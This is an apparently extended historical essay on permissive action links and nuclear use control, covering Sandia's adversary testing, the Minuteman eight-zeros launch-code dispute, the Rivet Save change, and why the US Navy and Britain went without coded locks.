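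The engineers had no performance specification, which was unusual in weapons work. They did not know which attackers the lock had to resist, or what the weapon should do when it detected one. Sandia therefore created a "Counter-Effort" division to simulate the attackers, and borrowed Kane and another specialist as tutors. The adversary teams tested the design and, in effect, helped write the specification.

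One large limit of their work was that adversary simulation, as Stevens defined it, covered only the protective hardware, not the management of codes or other administrative procedures. A blackhat could report that a lock was very hard to open without the code, but his job did not include checking how many people had the code.

The advanced development projects were complete by the end of 1965. Sandia disbanded the design team and shelved the technology until a customer wanted it. The adversary division started looking for uses outside weapons.

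### Why Sandia kept safety separate

In January 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off when the bombs hit the ground, scattering radioactive material over farmland. An Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller then recommended studying whether to fit a mechanical safety device inside every bomb. In December Livermore proposed a design. Stevens writes that approving it would have implicitly ended the policy of keeping safety and use-control requirements separate.

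Jack Howard of Sandia objected in a letter to Teller in March 1967. He had recently returned from the Pentagon, where he had been the senior official for atomic weapons and had taken part in the recovery at Palomares. Howard accepted that coded switches could serve safety, control or both, but he wanted designers to study the combination carefully before using them mainly for safety. He also insisted that releasing the lock should not remove a necessary safety feature.

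A crew unlocks its weapon well before using it, so a coded switch that was also the main protection against accidents would stop protecting the weapon just as an accident became more likely. Howard also warned that careless attempts to make a weapon safer could make it more dangerous, for instance by giving lightning a new path into it. He reminded Teller that mechanical safety systems already in service had made weapons less reliable.

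Safety devices and locks also need different evidence that they work. In 1968 Carl Walske, who held Howard's former post at the Pentagon, set numerical standards for safety. Before the crew sent a weapon its arming signals, the chance of a nuclear detonation was to be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. Engineers can estimate such figures by burning, dropping and crushing components and counting the failures. They can't do the same for a lock, because an attacker looks for its weakest point and may learn from earlier attempts. Secrecy matters only for the lock. The signals that operate safety switches are usually unclassified, since hiding them wouldn't prevent a fire or a crash.

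### Who should hold the codes

Giving many officers an unlock code creates a risk that one of them will misuse it or let it leak. But if only one headquarters holds the code, a single explosion there may leave every crew unable to use its weapon, as Lemnitzer feared in 1962.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose that each place holding the code has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it during some period of peace and a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed at the start of a war. With ten holders instead of one, the risk of at least one leak rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent, while the risk that the enemy destroys every holder falls to 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

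Splitting the code has the opposite effect. If two places hold half each, a thief needs both halves, so the risk of a complete leak falls to one in 10,000. But losing either half locks the crew out, and the risk of that is 75 per cent. These sums are too simple because they treat every leak and every explosion as independent. An enemy would try to hit all the headquarters at once, and one careless procedure could expose every copy of a code.

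Later locks gave commanders more options. With Category D, one transmission could unlock a chosen group of weapons and leave the others locked. Commanders could therefore send fewer messages over damaged communications, but a leaked code could expose the whole group until someone changed it. Training codes produced a realistic response without unlocking the weapon, so crews could practise without learning the real code. Other codes let guards disable a weapon they were about to lose.

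Commanders could also use more than one lock. In some aircraft the crew could operate the PALs from the cockpit, but the B-1 bomber lacked this feature, apparently to save money. Partly for that reason, the procedure for B-1s on alert was to unlock the PALs in their weapons before take-off. The crew still could not use the weapons until it received a code for a separate system on the aircraft.

The laboratories were responsible for designing the lock, and the services for the connection between the commander and the warhead. In a 1975 paper, Stevens and a colleague from Livermore called the services' part one of the most important in the system, and added that a control chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Sandia's blackhats had tested only the warhead end of that chain.

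### The president and those with advance authority

In 1948, before coded locks existed, Harry Truman refused to give the military custody of atomic bombs. He said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. A PAL addresses that worry well, but it was never meant to restrain presidents. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, explains that the president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons and has no legal duty to consult anyone or get approval. Once the president gives a valid order, the system is supposed to get the codes to the crews, so the lock offers no protection against a president who is mistaken, drunk or deranged.

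For much of the Cold War the locks also did not restrain certain senior commanders, because presidents had given them authority in advance. Dwight Eisenhower began in April 1956 by allowing air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved broader instructions that let certain commanders authorise nuclear use in response to a major attack if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him.

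In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy about what might happen if Soviet forces made a major move and a local commander had no contact with the White House. That officer, he wrote, could begin a nuclear war "on his own initiative". Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in NATO, but he also kept Eisenhower's instructions, which allowed some officers to order nuclear use without him. To use a locked weapon under those instructions, an officer needed the code or a way to reach someone who had it.

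Another set of standing orders went further, calling for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if only one of them had attacked. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with Lyndon Johnson recommended changing these orders, and he did. Among other changes, he told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

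Later presidents continued to cut back advance authority. Knight-Boyle reports that the last formal case appears to have ended in 1992, when the commander of North American air defence lost a narrow permission to use low-yield weapons. She attributes the change to a growing belief that the risks outweighed the benefits, and partly to better warning and communications. A president who is confident of reaching the forces during an attack has less reason to delegate authority or to spread the codes widely.

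### How long it took to fit the locks

In 1962, the AEC estimated that by August 1964 it could fit locks to all the weapons Kennedy chose. Early trouble with batteries and chargers was a sign that the estimate was optimistic.

In April 1973 Major General Edward Giller of the AEC gave a reassuring official account of the locks to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose tour of Europe had started the programme. He said that Kennedy's directive had put electromechanical locks on bombs, and mechanical locks of the Army's own design on artillery shells and Army missiles. He gave this account in writing because, when he reached the subject of PALs, Symington said that the members were all "pretty well informed about that" and suggested that he file it for the record.

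Symington asked which American weapons had no PAL, but censors deleted the reply. Giller also said that new weapons would get new locks with multiple codes, but that there were no plans to fit these locks to existing weapons. He said one item, whose name the censors removed, cost $30,000 a bomb, which he called expensive. The item was probably the new lock or something that worked with it.

The old weapons were also technically hard to refit. In their 1975 paper, Stevens and his colleague wrote that engineers could add some improvements to existing weapons, but that most major advances had to wait for a replacement warhead. Putting the lock deep inside the weapon had made it hard to bypass, and presumably also hard to install later. Few new warheads were on the way when Sandia finished its work in 1965, so for years there was no new warhead to put the tamper response in.

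In 1974, during an armed quarrel between two NATO members, the secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, learned that many of the tactical nuclear weapons in the two countries had no PALs, and that some of the countries' military commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, described this in a memoir published thirty years later. He does not name the countries, but they were almost certainly Greece and Turkey, which came close to war that summer when Turkish troops invaded Cyprus. Holifield had warned in 1962 about officers in an allied country seizing American weapons, but twelve years later many of the weapons still lacked the locks his committee had wanted.

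Fitting the remaining locks took about two more years, according to Reed's memoir. The memoir is also the source for the word "many", for which Reed gives no number. The deleted answer from 1973 fits his story, since Giller would have had little to list if every weapon had a lock. If Reed is right, the job ended some twelve years after the AEC's target date, though the target had not allowed for the new weapons that the Army and Air Force brought to Europe in the meantime. Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, wrote in 2004 that the bombers and strategic missiles received their own use-control systems at about the same time, by 1976 or 1977.

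Stein and Feaver's study estimated that in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. This doesn't contradict Reed's date, because officials counted a mechanical combination lock as a PAL, so a programme could be complete while much of the hardware was of the oldest kind. Giller's testimony suggests that most of those locks were on the Army's shells and missiles. Some weapons in Europe may still have had combination locks with three or four digits sixteen years after Sandia had finished developing a weapon that could disable itself.

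## The Minuteman launch code of eight zeros

The best-known story about a nuclear lock comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer. He said that the Minuteman missiles in the United States had a coded lock, but that the Air Force kept it set to 00000000, a combination every crew knew, until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used such a code.

The Minuteman is an intercontinental missile that sits in an underground silo. Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, put the first ones on alert in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The force grew to 1,000 missiles. Each underground launch control centre had a crew of two officers on duty, and five centres shared control of a squadron of fifty missiles.

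### What Blair told McNamara

In January 2004 Blair asked Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, what he had believed at the time about locks on the Minuteman. Blair described the conversation a month later in a column, *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004). McNamara said he had personally seen to it that the missiles got locks, which he thought essential to central control. When Blair told him that everyone had known the combination, McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," and asked who had authorised it.

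According to the column, SAC had "quietly decided" to set the locks to zeros, and they were still at zeros when Blair served in the early to mid-1970s. This setting in effect left the locks open, and his launch checklist told the crew to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit.

Blair is the only source for this conversation, which took place almost thirty-six years after McNamara left the Pentagon. It is decent evidence of what McNamara had believed, but no evidence about the panel itself, because McNamara was reacting to what Blair had just told him. Blair knew the panel firsthand, but only from the 1970s, after McNamara had left.

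### A lock on launching

In the column, Blair called the device a permissive action link (PAL). Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher who had studied PALs, objected on a cryptography mailing list that Blair was confusing a PAL, which is part of the weapon, with the Minuteman lock, which controlled the missile's launch. Blair made the same distinction in *MAD Fiction* (2014), his review of a book on nuclear accidents. He wrote that the code prepared the missile to accept a launch command, and that the warhead's detonation then depended on its environmental sensors.

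Launching a Minuteman takes two steps. The crew first enables the missile, and the disputed code belongs to this step. An officer quoted in Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button* compared enabling the missile to cocking a pistol. Both officers then turn their keys and switches together, which counts as one vote to launch, and the missile normally needs a second vote from another crew. In 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *'Peace Through Deterrence' in Underground Bunkers* described a launch centre where the keyholes were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both keys.

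A thief who took the warhead from a silo would therefore have left this lock behind, whatever code SAC had chosen. Knowing the code would also have been of little use to an outsider, because an unauthorised launch still required two officers to act together, and usually a second pair elsewhere. Blair pointed out that, as an exception, a single crew's vote could launch the whole squadron after a delay if the other crews were dead or did nothing to stop it. This exception served the "always" goal by letting one surviving crew carry out a launch order after an attack.

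A secret unlock code would have stopped even officers who conspired to launch, because none of them would have known it. It would also have helped against forged orders. Blair told Burr that two Minuteman crew members could have composed a launch order that looked authentic to the entire missile force. If every real order had to carry a code that no crew held, they could not have supplied it.

The difference between the two kinds of lock also affects which rule SAC may have broken. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) summarised Blair's charge as a violation of the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive. But that directive, Memorandum 160, was about weapons in NATO, not missiles in the United States. Bellovin went further, arguing that PALs had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. That overstates how narrow Kennedy's purposes were,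 since Jerome Wiesner's memorandum to him had listed misuse by American troops among the dangers. Still, the main evidence that SAC defied a civilian order is McNamara's recollection that he had insisted on the locks.

### The denial and the documents

The story spread again in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. According to Nextgov, the reply was that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM". Blair quoted the wording as "enable or launch". The Air Force also said that crews must first enable a missile and then command it to launch from two separate centres, using codes that the centres do not store, according to Commonplace Facts (2020), a popular history site. Blair called the response misleading at best.

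Blair (2015) answered in detail from two technical manuals and SAC's official history of 1977. The first manual, in an edition effective from June 1973, shows the launch enable panel with its eight numbered wheels all at zero, and gives 00000000 as the setting "under normal conditions". That setting could have been just a resting position. The second manual, dated March 1978, uses the same phrase for a new panel set to P7P7P7P7P7P7, which was certainly not the unlock code because the crew had to replace it before launching.

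The launch checklist in the 1973 manual is better evidence. At step five a crew member turns a switch on the panel to "enable". The checklist has no earlier step for entering a code and never mentions an unlock code. If the crew left the wheels alone, the panel must have enabled the missiles with the wheels at zero. The 1978 checklist adds a step, 16A, in which a crew member inserts the unlock code before turning the switch. Blair wrote that this was the first reference to unlock codes in a series of manuals going back to 1962.

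The comparison has a weakness that Blair did not discuss. The designations on the two manuals show that the earlier one was for the Minuteman II and the later one for the Minuteman III, so a sceptic could attribute the extra step to a difference between the missiles.

SAC's history makes that explanation unlikely. The command's historians finished it in August 1978, decades before the public dispute. They wrote that SAC had needed to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code" from the centre. A remodelled panel would then enable the missiles only after the crew received an unlock code in the message authorising launch. So by SAC's own account, the crew had what it needed to enable its missiles before the change. The passage does not say which digits were on the panel.

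The two sides may have been describing different things. In the 1973 manual, turning the switch makes a "secure code" available to a second panel, which transmits the enable command. Perhaps the equipment stored a secret code and released it when the wheels were at zero. The Air Force could then have been right about the signal that went to the missile, and Blair right about what the crew saw and did. This is conjecture, but it fits all three documents. Even then, the lock would not have restrained the crew, because they could release the stored code by turning a switch.

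The Air Force's document for Congress showed the new panel, with its P7 setting, and described crews receiving a code as the practice in the 1970s and later. That was true from 1977. Blair complained that the document did not indicate that the hardware and procedure had changed that year, and on this point his argument is stronger. It is less certain whether the code was literally eight zeros and when its use began. Press accounts give 1962 to 1977, but the quoted pages that describe the panel come from the 1970s, and for the first decade Blair relies on the absence of unlock codes from the older manuals.

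Blair also tried to show that the Air Force had long overstated the Minuteman's safety. He quoted a crew manual from 1962, when officials were calling the missile's safety perfect. The manual warned that one alarm meant about half the conditions for launch had been met, and that one more error or malfunction could start a countdown. The warning is a reason to read official assurances carefully, but it concerns accidental launch and has no bearing on the code.

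### Why SAC might have wanted zeros

Blair described SAC's motive slightly differently in two accounts. In the 2004 column, he wrote that the command worried far less about unauthorised launches than about the safeguards interfering with a wartime order. In a letter published four years later as Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008), he said the motive was fear of "decapitation", an attack that kills the leaders who would have to send the codes. He added that the command had hidden the circumvention from the Pentagon and the White House.

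The two explanations are compatible, because a lock could obstruct a launch order if headquarters had been knocked out. Lemnitzer had raised this case about Europe in 1962. Bellovin, too, was unsurprised by the zeros, given how much the Pentagon worried that a malfunction or a failed procedure would prevent the use of its weapons.

But Blair's evidence for the motive is much weaker than his evidence for the practice. He had worked in a launch centre and in the unit that flew SAC's airborne command post, so he was well placed to know the checklist and the attitudes around him. However, he was not present when the setting was chosen, and he quoted no order or memorandum giving SAC's reasons. It is also hard to judge how secret the decision was. The 1973 manual was unclassified, and Blair appealed to the memories of thousands of former crew members. SAC may have concealed the practice from its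 civilian superiors or simply never mentioned it to them.

### Rivet Save

The 1977 change came out of a programme to save manpower. *An Analysis of the Effects of the Rivet Save Modification* describes the thirty-six-hour tour that crews worked before it. Anderson and Barnett, two Air Force captains, wrote the paper to find out whether the new schedule had hurt officers' grades in a graduate programme on the missile bases (it had not), and they had no stake in the later dispute about codes. Under the old schedule, a crew spent twelve hours underground, rested above ground for twelve while another crew took over, and then went down for twelve more. Both officers had to stay awake on duty under the two-man rule, which forbade anyone to be alone with critical components.

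Craig Manson, who served at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, told the National Park Service that the forty-hour version of the routine there was "really draining physiologically". Blair maintained that crews slept on duty anyway and that the Air Force knowingly tolerated it.

If one officer could officially sleep in the launch centre, the crew could stay down for twenty-four hours and the Air Force would not need a second crew to cover the rest period. Under the old schedule, each officer did about five tours a month, with twenty-four hours underground in each, or 120 hours in total. Under the new one, an officer did up to eight tours, or 192 hours. Two-thirds of the old workforce could do the same work by averaging seven and a half tours, or 180 hours, each. Counting the old rest periods, an officer's total time on tour each month hardly changed, and the Air Force saved money because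 it no longer paid officers to rest above ground.

Letting one officer sleep created a security problem, however, because the enabling code was in the launch centre and only the other officer was awake to guard the equipment. The *SAC Missile Chronology 1939–1988*, an official list of events, refers to "the remote possibility of an unauthorized launch by a single crew member", which the new circuitry would eliminate. SAC took the code out of the launch centre and arranged to send it with the launch order. The modification also included seals that would show whether anyone had tampered with the components under two-man control.

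Air Force headquarters authorised the programme, named Rivet Save, on 6 September 1974. Boeing received permission to start making the new panels in February 1976. The new arrangements took effect in July 1977, and between October 1977 and March 1978 SAC cut the authorised crew force by about 600, or one-third.

Blair left the Air Force in 1974 and pressed it, first by letter and then through intermediaries in Congress, to consider the risk of terrorists seizing control of missiles. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article on the terrorist threat that urged the Air Force to activate the locks. The Air Force had authorised the change three years earlier, and Boeing had clearance to produce the panels before the article appeared. Even so, Blair's column follows its mention of the article with the sentence "The locks were activated in 1977", and Bellovin credited the article with a swift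 official response. Blair's private lobbying may have helped, but the reason in the official records is manpower, and Blair gave the same explanation in 2015.

So the lock came into force when SAC had a use for it. For years the command had apparently seen a secret code only as a possible obstacle in war, meant to address a danger it did not take very seriously. Under Rivet Save, accepting the code let SAC run the same missiles with 600 fewer people. The code also reduced readiness only modestly, because crews already had to wait for a message before launching, and that message now included the code.

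In the arrangement Blair described in 2008, commanders throughout the military held the codes, so that no single attack could destroy everyone who had them. He wrote that the president's own codes were neither necessary nor sufficient to enable a missile. The *Los Angeles Times*, however, had reported in 1988 that only the president or a successor had the codes, and Wiese writes that the National Security Agency and Strategic Command provide codes to both the president and the missile crews. If Blair's version is right, the lock restrained the officers in the launch centres but never gave the White House the physical control that McNamara seems to have imagined.

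SAC also relaxed another safeguard in exchange for the lock by letting one officer nap while the other kept watch. Blair had campaigned for the lock but doubted that the napping was a good idea, and he wrote that the officer on watch sometimes fell asleep too. A crew that needed an outside code to enable its missiles was certainly less dangerous than one that did not, but two alert officers watching each other had also provided some protection.

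### What civilian overseers could see

In 1973, a Minuteman launch centre had a panel for enabling the missiles, with eight wheels for entering a code and a switch beneath them. A civilian official checking whether SAC had installed a coded device could truthfully have reported that it had. On Blair's account, McNamara's belief that the Minuteman had locks was correct but incomplete.

A lock restrains people only if they do not have the code. To check whether the crew had it, the visitor would have had to ask where the crew got its number, or read the launch checklist and notice that it had no step for entering one. Neither required access to the weapon's design. Sandia's kind of adversary testing would not have revealed the problem.

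The old panel might have been a poor lock even with a secret number. SAC replaced it instead of just choosing new digits, and its historians did not explain why. But the failure Blair described was in the operating procedure, and even a flawless panel would not have restrained anyone if it was set to zeros.

Civilians had trouble seeing SAC's procedures. Blair writes that for most of the Cold War even the senior officials responsible for nuclear war plans could not examine the book of attack options that an aide carried for the president. Caspar Weinberger, secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan, was the first to insist on seeing it. The unclassified Minuteman manual was presumably easier to obtain, but someone in McNamara's position would have needed a reason to look for a missing line on a checklist. Sandia's official history on film, *Always/Never*, omits the control of missile launches,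 although Blair had told its makers about the missing codes.

An overseer could have settled the matter by asking a crew to try to enable a specially modified Minuteman without receiving a code from outside. A similar exercise might expose a licensing function that had been installed in a chip but left switched off. In February 1974 SAC completed the first of a series of tests of "always", the requirement that missiles launch when ordered. Launch centres sent commands to the modified missiles to see whether they would respond, and eleven went through a successful simulated launch.

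## The US Navy and Britain, which went without coded locks

The Air Force accepted a coded lock for the Minuteman and, by Blair's account, set it so that it locked no crew out. The US Navy had no coded control on its missile submarines until the 1990s. As far as is publicly known, Britain has never put a coded lock on its own nuclear weapons.

### The case for leaving submarines out

Kennedy's 1962 order covered only weapons dispersed to NATO commands. In an essay reprinted by Common Dreams (2014), the journalist Eric Schlosser writes that the Air Force and the Navy for years blocked attempts to add coded switches to weapons that they alone held. They argued that a failure to receive the code from the White House in an emergency might be disastrous, and that locks might help a saboteur disable the weapons. Chet Holifield, whose committee had first asked for the locks, supported the Navy in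 Congress.

The Navy was only partly exempt. The option Kennedy chose had included weapons for carrier aircraft in European waters, and some naval weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, did have PALs, though the Navy activated them only when it brought the weapons ashore. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) lists a fairly advanced PAL, the Category D, on the warhead of the Navy's nuclear cruise missile. The most important exemption was for ballistic missile submarines. In *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war*, Sagalyn (2015) describes watching a launch drill on one of them, the USS Pennsylvania. Submarines of its class could each carry up to 24 Trident missiles.

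The Navy had four main arguments for treating these submarines differently. No ally had custody of the missiles, so the worry that had led to the first locks did not apply. A warhead on a submerged submarine would be very hard to steal. Communication with submerged boats was difficult, so a code might not get through. And a launch required several keys, loudspeaker announcements and most of the crew, so one officer could not carry it out alone or in secret.

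The first two arguments are sound, but they deal only with allies and thieves, not with misuse by the crew.

The argument about communications is weaker than it looks. The code could travel in the same message as the order, as it did for the Minuteman after 1977, so a crew that missed the code would usually have missed the order too. A longer message takes longer to receive and is easier to garble, which matters on the slow radio links that reach a submerged submarine. Still, the argument is decisive only if a government wants its crews to be able to fire after everyone who could send them a message is dead.

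A large crew protects well against one deranged officer, but less well against a few officers whom everybody else trusts, because most of the crew never sees the order. A sailor who readies a missile tube relies on colleagues who say they have checked the order. The protection therefore depends mostly on how many people verify it and how independent they are of each other. Elliott also points out that elaborate launch procedures take time and could prevent a launch. A navy that relies on them still faces the always/never problem.

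### The review of 1992

The exemption came up for review at the end of the Cold War. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, chartered an advisory committee on nuclear "fail-safe and risk reduction", chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Much of its 1992 report is still secret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, describes the declassified parts in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026).

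Cheney asked the committee whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and ensure prompt use when ordered. The report called these two demands "assure/assure-against". He also asked whether coded control devices on sea-based weapons were desirable and feasible. The committee heard from authorities outside government, had teams play the adversary, and took account of dissenting views in its study groups. One working group considered cryptographically coded electronic locks for every nuclear weapon system at sea.

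The committee recommended a device that would prevent a submarine crew from using its missiles without a message from outside the boat. NTI finds "compelling evidence" that the Pentagon carried this out, since the 1994 Nuclear Posture Review and the department's 1995 annual statement to Congress both referred to plans for it. NTI dates completion to 1996 or 1997, based on secondary sources. The most exact published date for full implementation is 1 October 1997.

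The declassified text, as NTI summarises it, gives no argument for the device. The committee believed that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared, and it worried more about proliferation and unpredictability. This suggests a reason for the change, since the Navy's best argument against coded locks had been that an attack might cut the boats off before a code could reach them, and by 1992 such an attack seemed far less likely. No published account mentions an unauthorised launch attempt that might have forced the change.

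The new device only partly ended the exemption, because it appears to control the launch and not the warhead, like the Minuteman lock and unlike a PAL. Eight years after the work was finished, Elliott still listed whether Trident warheads had PALs as unknown.

The committee also studied devices that would destroy a missile after launch, which would have given a government a last chance to stop an unauthorised attack. Little is public about what it recommended. But John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was the British defence ministry's senior policy officer for nuclear command and control, writes that nobody can redirect or destroy a British Trident missile once it has left the submarine (Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*). Britain draws its missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, so American missiles probably have no such device either.

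### A small key for a British bomb

The BBC programme Newsnight reported on 15 November 2007 that, until the early days of Tony Blair's government, a member of the Royal Air Force (RAF) armed a nuclear bomb by turning a bicycle lock key (summarised by the historian P. D. Smith (2007) in *British nukes were protected by bike locks*). According to the socialist news site WSWS (2007), the bomb itself had no other security, and the RAF withdrew its last nuclear bomb in 1998.

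Britain's WE.177 bomb entered service with the RAF in 1966 and later with the Royal Navy. John Walker, a Foreign Office official, wrote its history from papers in the National Archives (*A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme*, 2019). By 1977 Britain had 270 of the bombs, with yields from half a kiloton to about 450 kilotons, the largest roughly thirty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

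Walker found that in March 1964 the project's steering committee decided to fit a "safety lock" to the unit that ground crews used to prepare the weapon. The lock would keep people away from the setting switches, so that nobody could cause an irregular detonation or turn the bomb into a dud. This is probably the lock that Newsnight described. If so, it did its modest job reasonably well, and critics in 2007 judged it by a purpose it wasn't designed for. Turning the key didn't set off the bomb, which needed at least five separate inputs or actions, as well as the right power supply and release conditions from the aircraft. However, those requirements protected against accidents, and an insider would have known about them. The key also lacked a code's main advantage, since a distant headquarters can withhold a code until the moment of use.

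Britain therefore had to control the people and the keys. When the Royal Navy received its own WE.177s, officials drew up procedures meant to keep the bombs' release under political control. Each ship would keep its "strike enabling keys" and the tables for checking that an order was genuine in one combination safe inside another, under a two-man rule. Walker thinks the general election of June 1970 may have delayed the procedures' adoption. By that month the bombs were already aboard two ships, *Eagle* and *Blake*.

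The US Navy's point about the low risk of capture applied less well to bombs on surface ships and airfields. In 1982 two British carriers and two frigates sailed for the Falklands War with live WE.177s on board. As they neared the South Atlantic, the Royal Navy moved all the weapons to the carriers, whose armoured magazines lay deep in the hull. RAF squadrons in Germany had meanwhile replaced their American bombs with WE.177s. Kennedy's order had required coded locks on the American bombs, but the WE.177s came under British rules and used a key. Britain promised to consult the German government before using them, if time allowed, and installed a hotline between London and Bonn.

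### The Royal Navy's objection

The BBC also reported that the Royal Navy had objected to coded locks because they would imply distrust of its officers. This objection differed from the US Navy's, which was based on the circumstances of its submarines.

The objection has some merit. A submarine captain has served for many years under close observation, and careful selection is a real safeguard. A lock that insulted good officers might also have driven some of them away. But the Royal Navy had already accepted that any one officer might misuse a weapon. Its two-man rule and pair of safes make sense only on that assumption, and nobody seems to have found them insulting. Any user with enough prestige could make the same objection equally well, including a chip maker or a large buyer seeking an exemption, and it gives an overseer no way to tell which users are trustworthy.

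The defence ministry made a different argument in 2007. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) reports that the ministry called safeguards like the PAL "not relevant" to Trident because a launch required a coordinated effort by key individuals among a crew of 150. The commanders on board would first have to be satisfied that the prime minister had given the order. This was the US Navy's argument about crew size, and it has the same weakness. The ministry added that its controls were "tested and audited", but declined to describe them.

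### Submarines that must be able to fire alone

Gower gives a better reason, which the government did not formally make public until 2008. Each prime minister writes a sealed letter to the commander of every missile submarine, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The commander may open it only after a long series of checks. Gower writes that because of this "last resort" policy, the system contains no physical or electronic PALs. He adds that each boat can be presumed to sail with all the information it needs to launch.

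The argument about communications is therefore decisive for Britain. The United States has many headquarters spread over a continent, and could hope that one of them would survive to send a code. Britain is small, and one large attack might leave nobody to send one. If the code had to come from London, the letter would then be useless. The Royal Navy could have kept a code in a safe on board, but the lock would have been only as strong as the safe.

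The rest of the British system depends on people checking one another. From the moment the prime minister authenticates an order, two operators handle it at every stage. On the submarine, two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate and decode it with separate sets of cryptographic material. The captain therefore cannot act alone if everyone follows the rules. But according to the UK Defence Journal, a captain with the crew's support can launch without any code from the chain of command. The missiles have had no targets set since 1994 and are normally at several days' notice to fire, which gives people more time to discover an error.

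British ministers have tended to talk about who can order a launch and not about physical controls on the weapons. In 1995, while the US Navy was preparing to add its new device, Lord Kennet asked whether the American-made Trident missiles for British submarines would have coded controls too. The government replied that it did not comment in detail on such arrangements (Hansard (1995)). Three decades later, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that "only the Prime Minister can authorise" the firing of British nuclear weapons, as George Allison reports. That is consistent with Gower's account, because an unlocked weapon can still have only one person entitled to order its use. When Keir Starmer visited the submarine *Vanguard* in March 2025, he watched a launch drill and the crew showed him where they keep the launch key on board, according to The Japan Times (2025).

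### How far the officers could be trusted

A signed comment beneath Gower's paper offers rare evidence about trust. Robert Forsyth, who held second-in-command and command posts in the Polaris force, Trident's predecessor, and left the Navy in 1981, wrote that he and his fellow officer had privately agreed not to carry out a first strike and to fire only if they had positive indications that Britain was under attack. Gower replied that, if this was true, it was a clear breach of their orders and of the prime minister's trust, and had left a "gaping hole" in the country's security.

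Forsyth's account is one man's recollection, and Gower allowed that it might be an opinion formed later. A PAL would have made no difference, because it cannot make an unwilling officer fire. Even so, the story damages the claim that officers of this standing could be relied on to follow orders. Forsyth had also run the course that trains British submarine captains, and he describes an agreement that his superiors apparently knew nothing about. His disobedience was on the side of restraint, which many people would find reassuring, but a system that relies on personal judgement also has to accept the risk that an officer will fire without orders.

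Politicians might also have refused. In the BBC radio documentary that made the letters widely known, the former defence secretary Denis Healey said he would not have retaliated if the decision had been his, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008).

### What a clean record can prove

No unauthorised use of a British or American naval weapon is known, and defenders of procedure can fairly point to this. Britain has kept a missile submarine at sea continuously since 1969, about 57 years. Suppose, for simplicity, that the risk of an unauthorised launch was the same every year. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of no such launch in that time would be 0.95⁵⁷, or about one in twenty, so a risk that high is unlikely. At 1 per cent a year, it would be 0.99⁵⁷, or about 56 per cent, so the record is compatible with a risk that no government would knowingly accept.

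It also can't show which safeguard deserves the credit, because they all operated together. Weapons with coded locks have the same clean record.

Better evidence would come from inspections, from exercises in which someone tried to get a false order accepted, and from a count of how often crews broke the two-man rule. Britain publishes none of this. Gower reports that an independent organisation within the ministry analyses every patrol, and that the system has never failed to deliver a test firing message when required. Those results concern whether a valid order would always get through, and he gives no comparable figures for how well the system prevents an unauthorised launch.

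By 1992 the US Navy had been sending missile submarines to sea for some thirty years without a known unauthorised launch, but the Kirkpatrick committee still recommended the coded device.

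## American offers of lock technology to other nuclear powers

Britain went without coded locks because it wanted its submarines to be able to fire after an attack had destroyed London. Neither the law nor distrust kept it from copying American locks. It had closer access to American nuclear technology than any other country, and since 1958 an agreement has allowed the two governments to exchange secret information about weapon design.

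Slocombe, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy from 1994 to 2001, writes in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (2006) that even in the depths of the Cold War, American policy was to encourage other nations to put locks on their nuclear weapons. Historians of the locks, including Stein and Feaver, reported that the United States had offered details of the design to other nuclear powers.

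*U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007), published in the New York Times in November 2007, remains the main public source on how much the United States handed over. Officials told Sanger and Broad that the United States had in the past shared ideas about these safeguards, but not technologies.

### The Soviet Union and France

American officials first approached the Soviet Union about locks around 1971, but the Soviets were not interested. Thomas Reed, the former Air Force secretary, wrote in his memoir that the Soviets never had PALs and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". This fits Slocombe's account that the KGB, the state security service, had physical control of the first Soviet weapons. A government that already uses one armed service to check another may see less need for a code.

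Reed may have overstated the absence of technical controls. Anatoli Gribkov, a retired Soviet general, implied in a 1994 book that Soviet weapons had such controls at some point. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil but could not use it, because the weapons depended on codes and a command system that Moscow controlled. So the Soviets did come to rely on something like a lock, but it is unknown whether the American approach influenced them.

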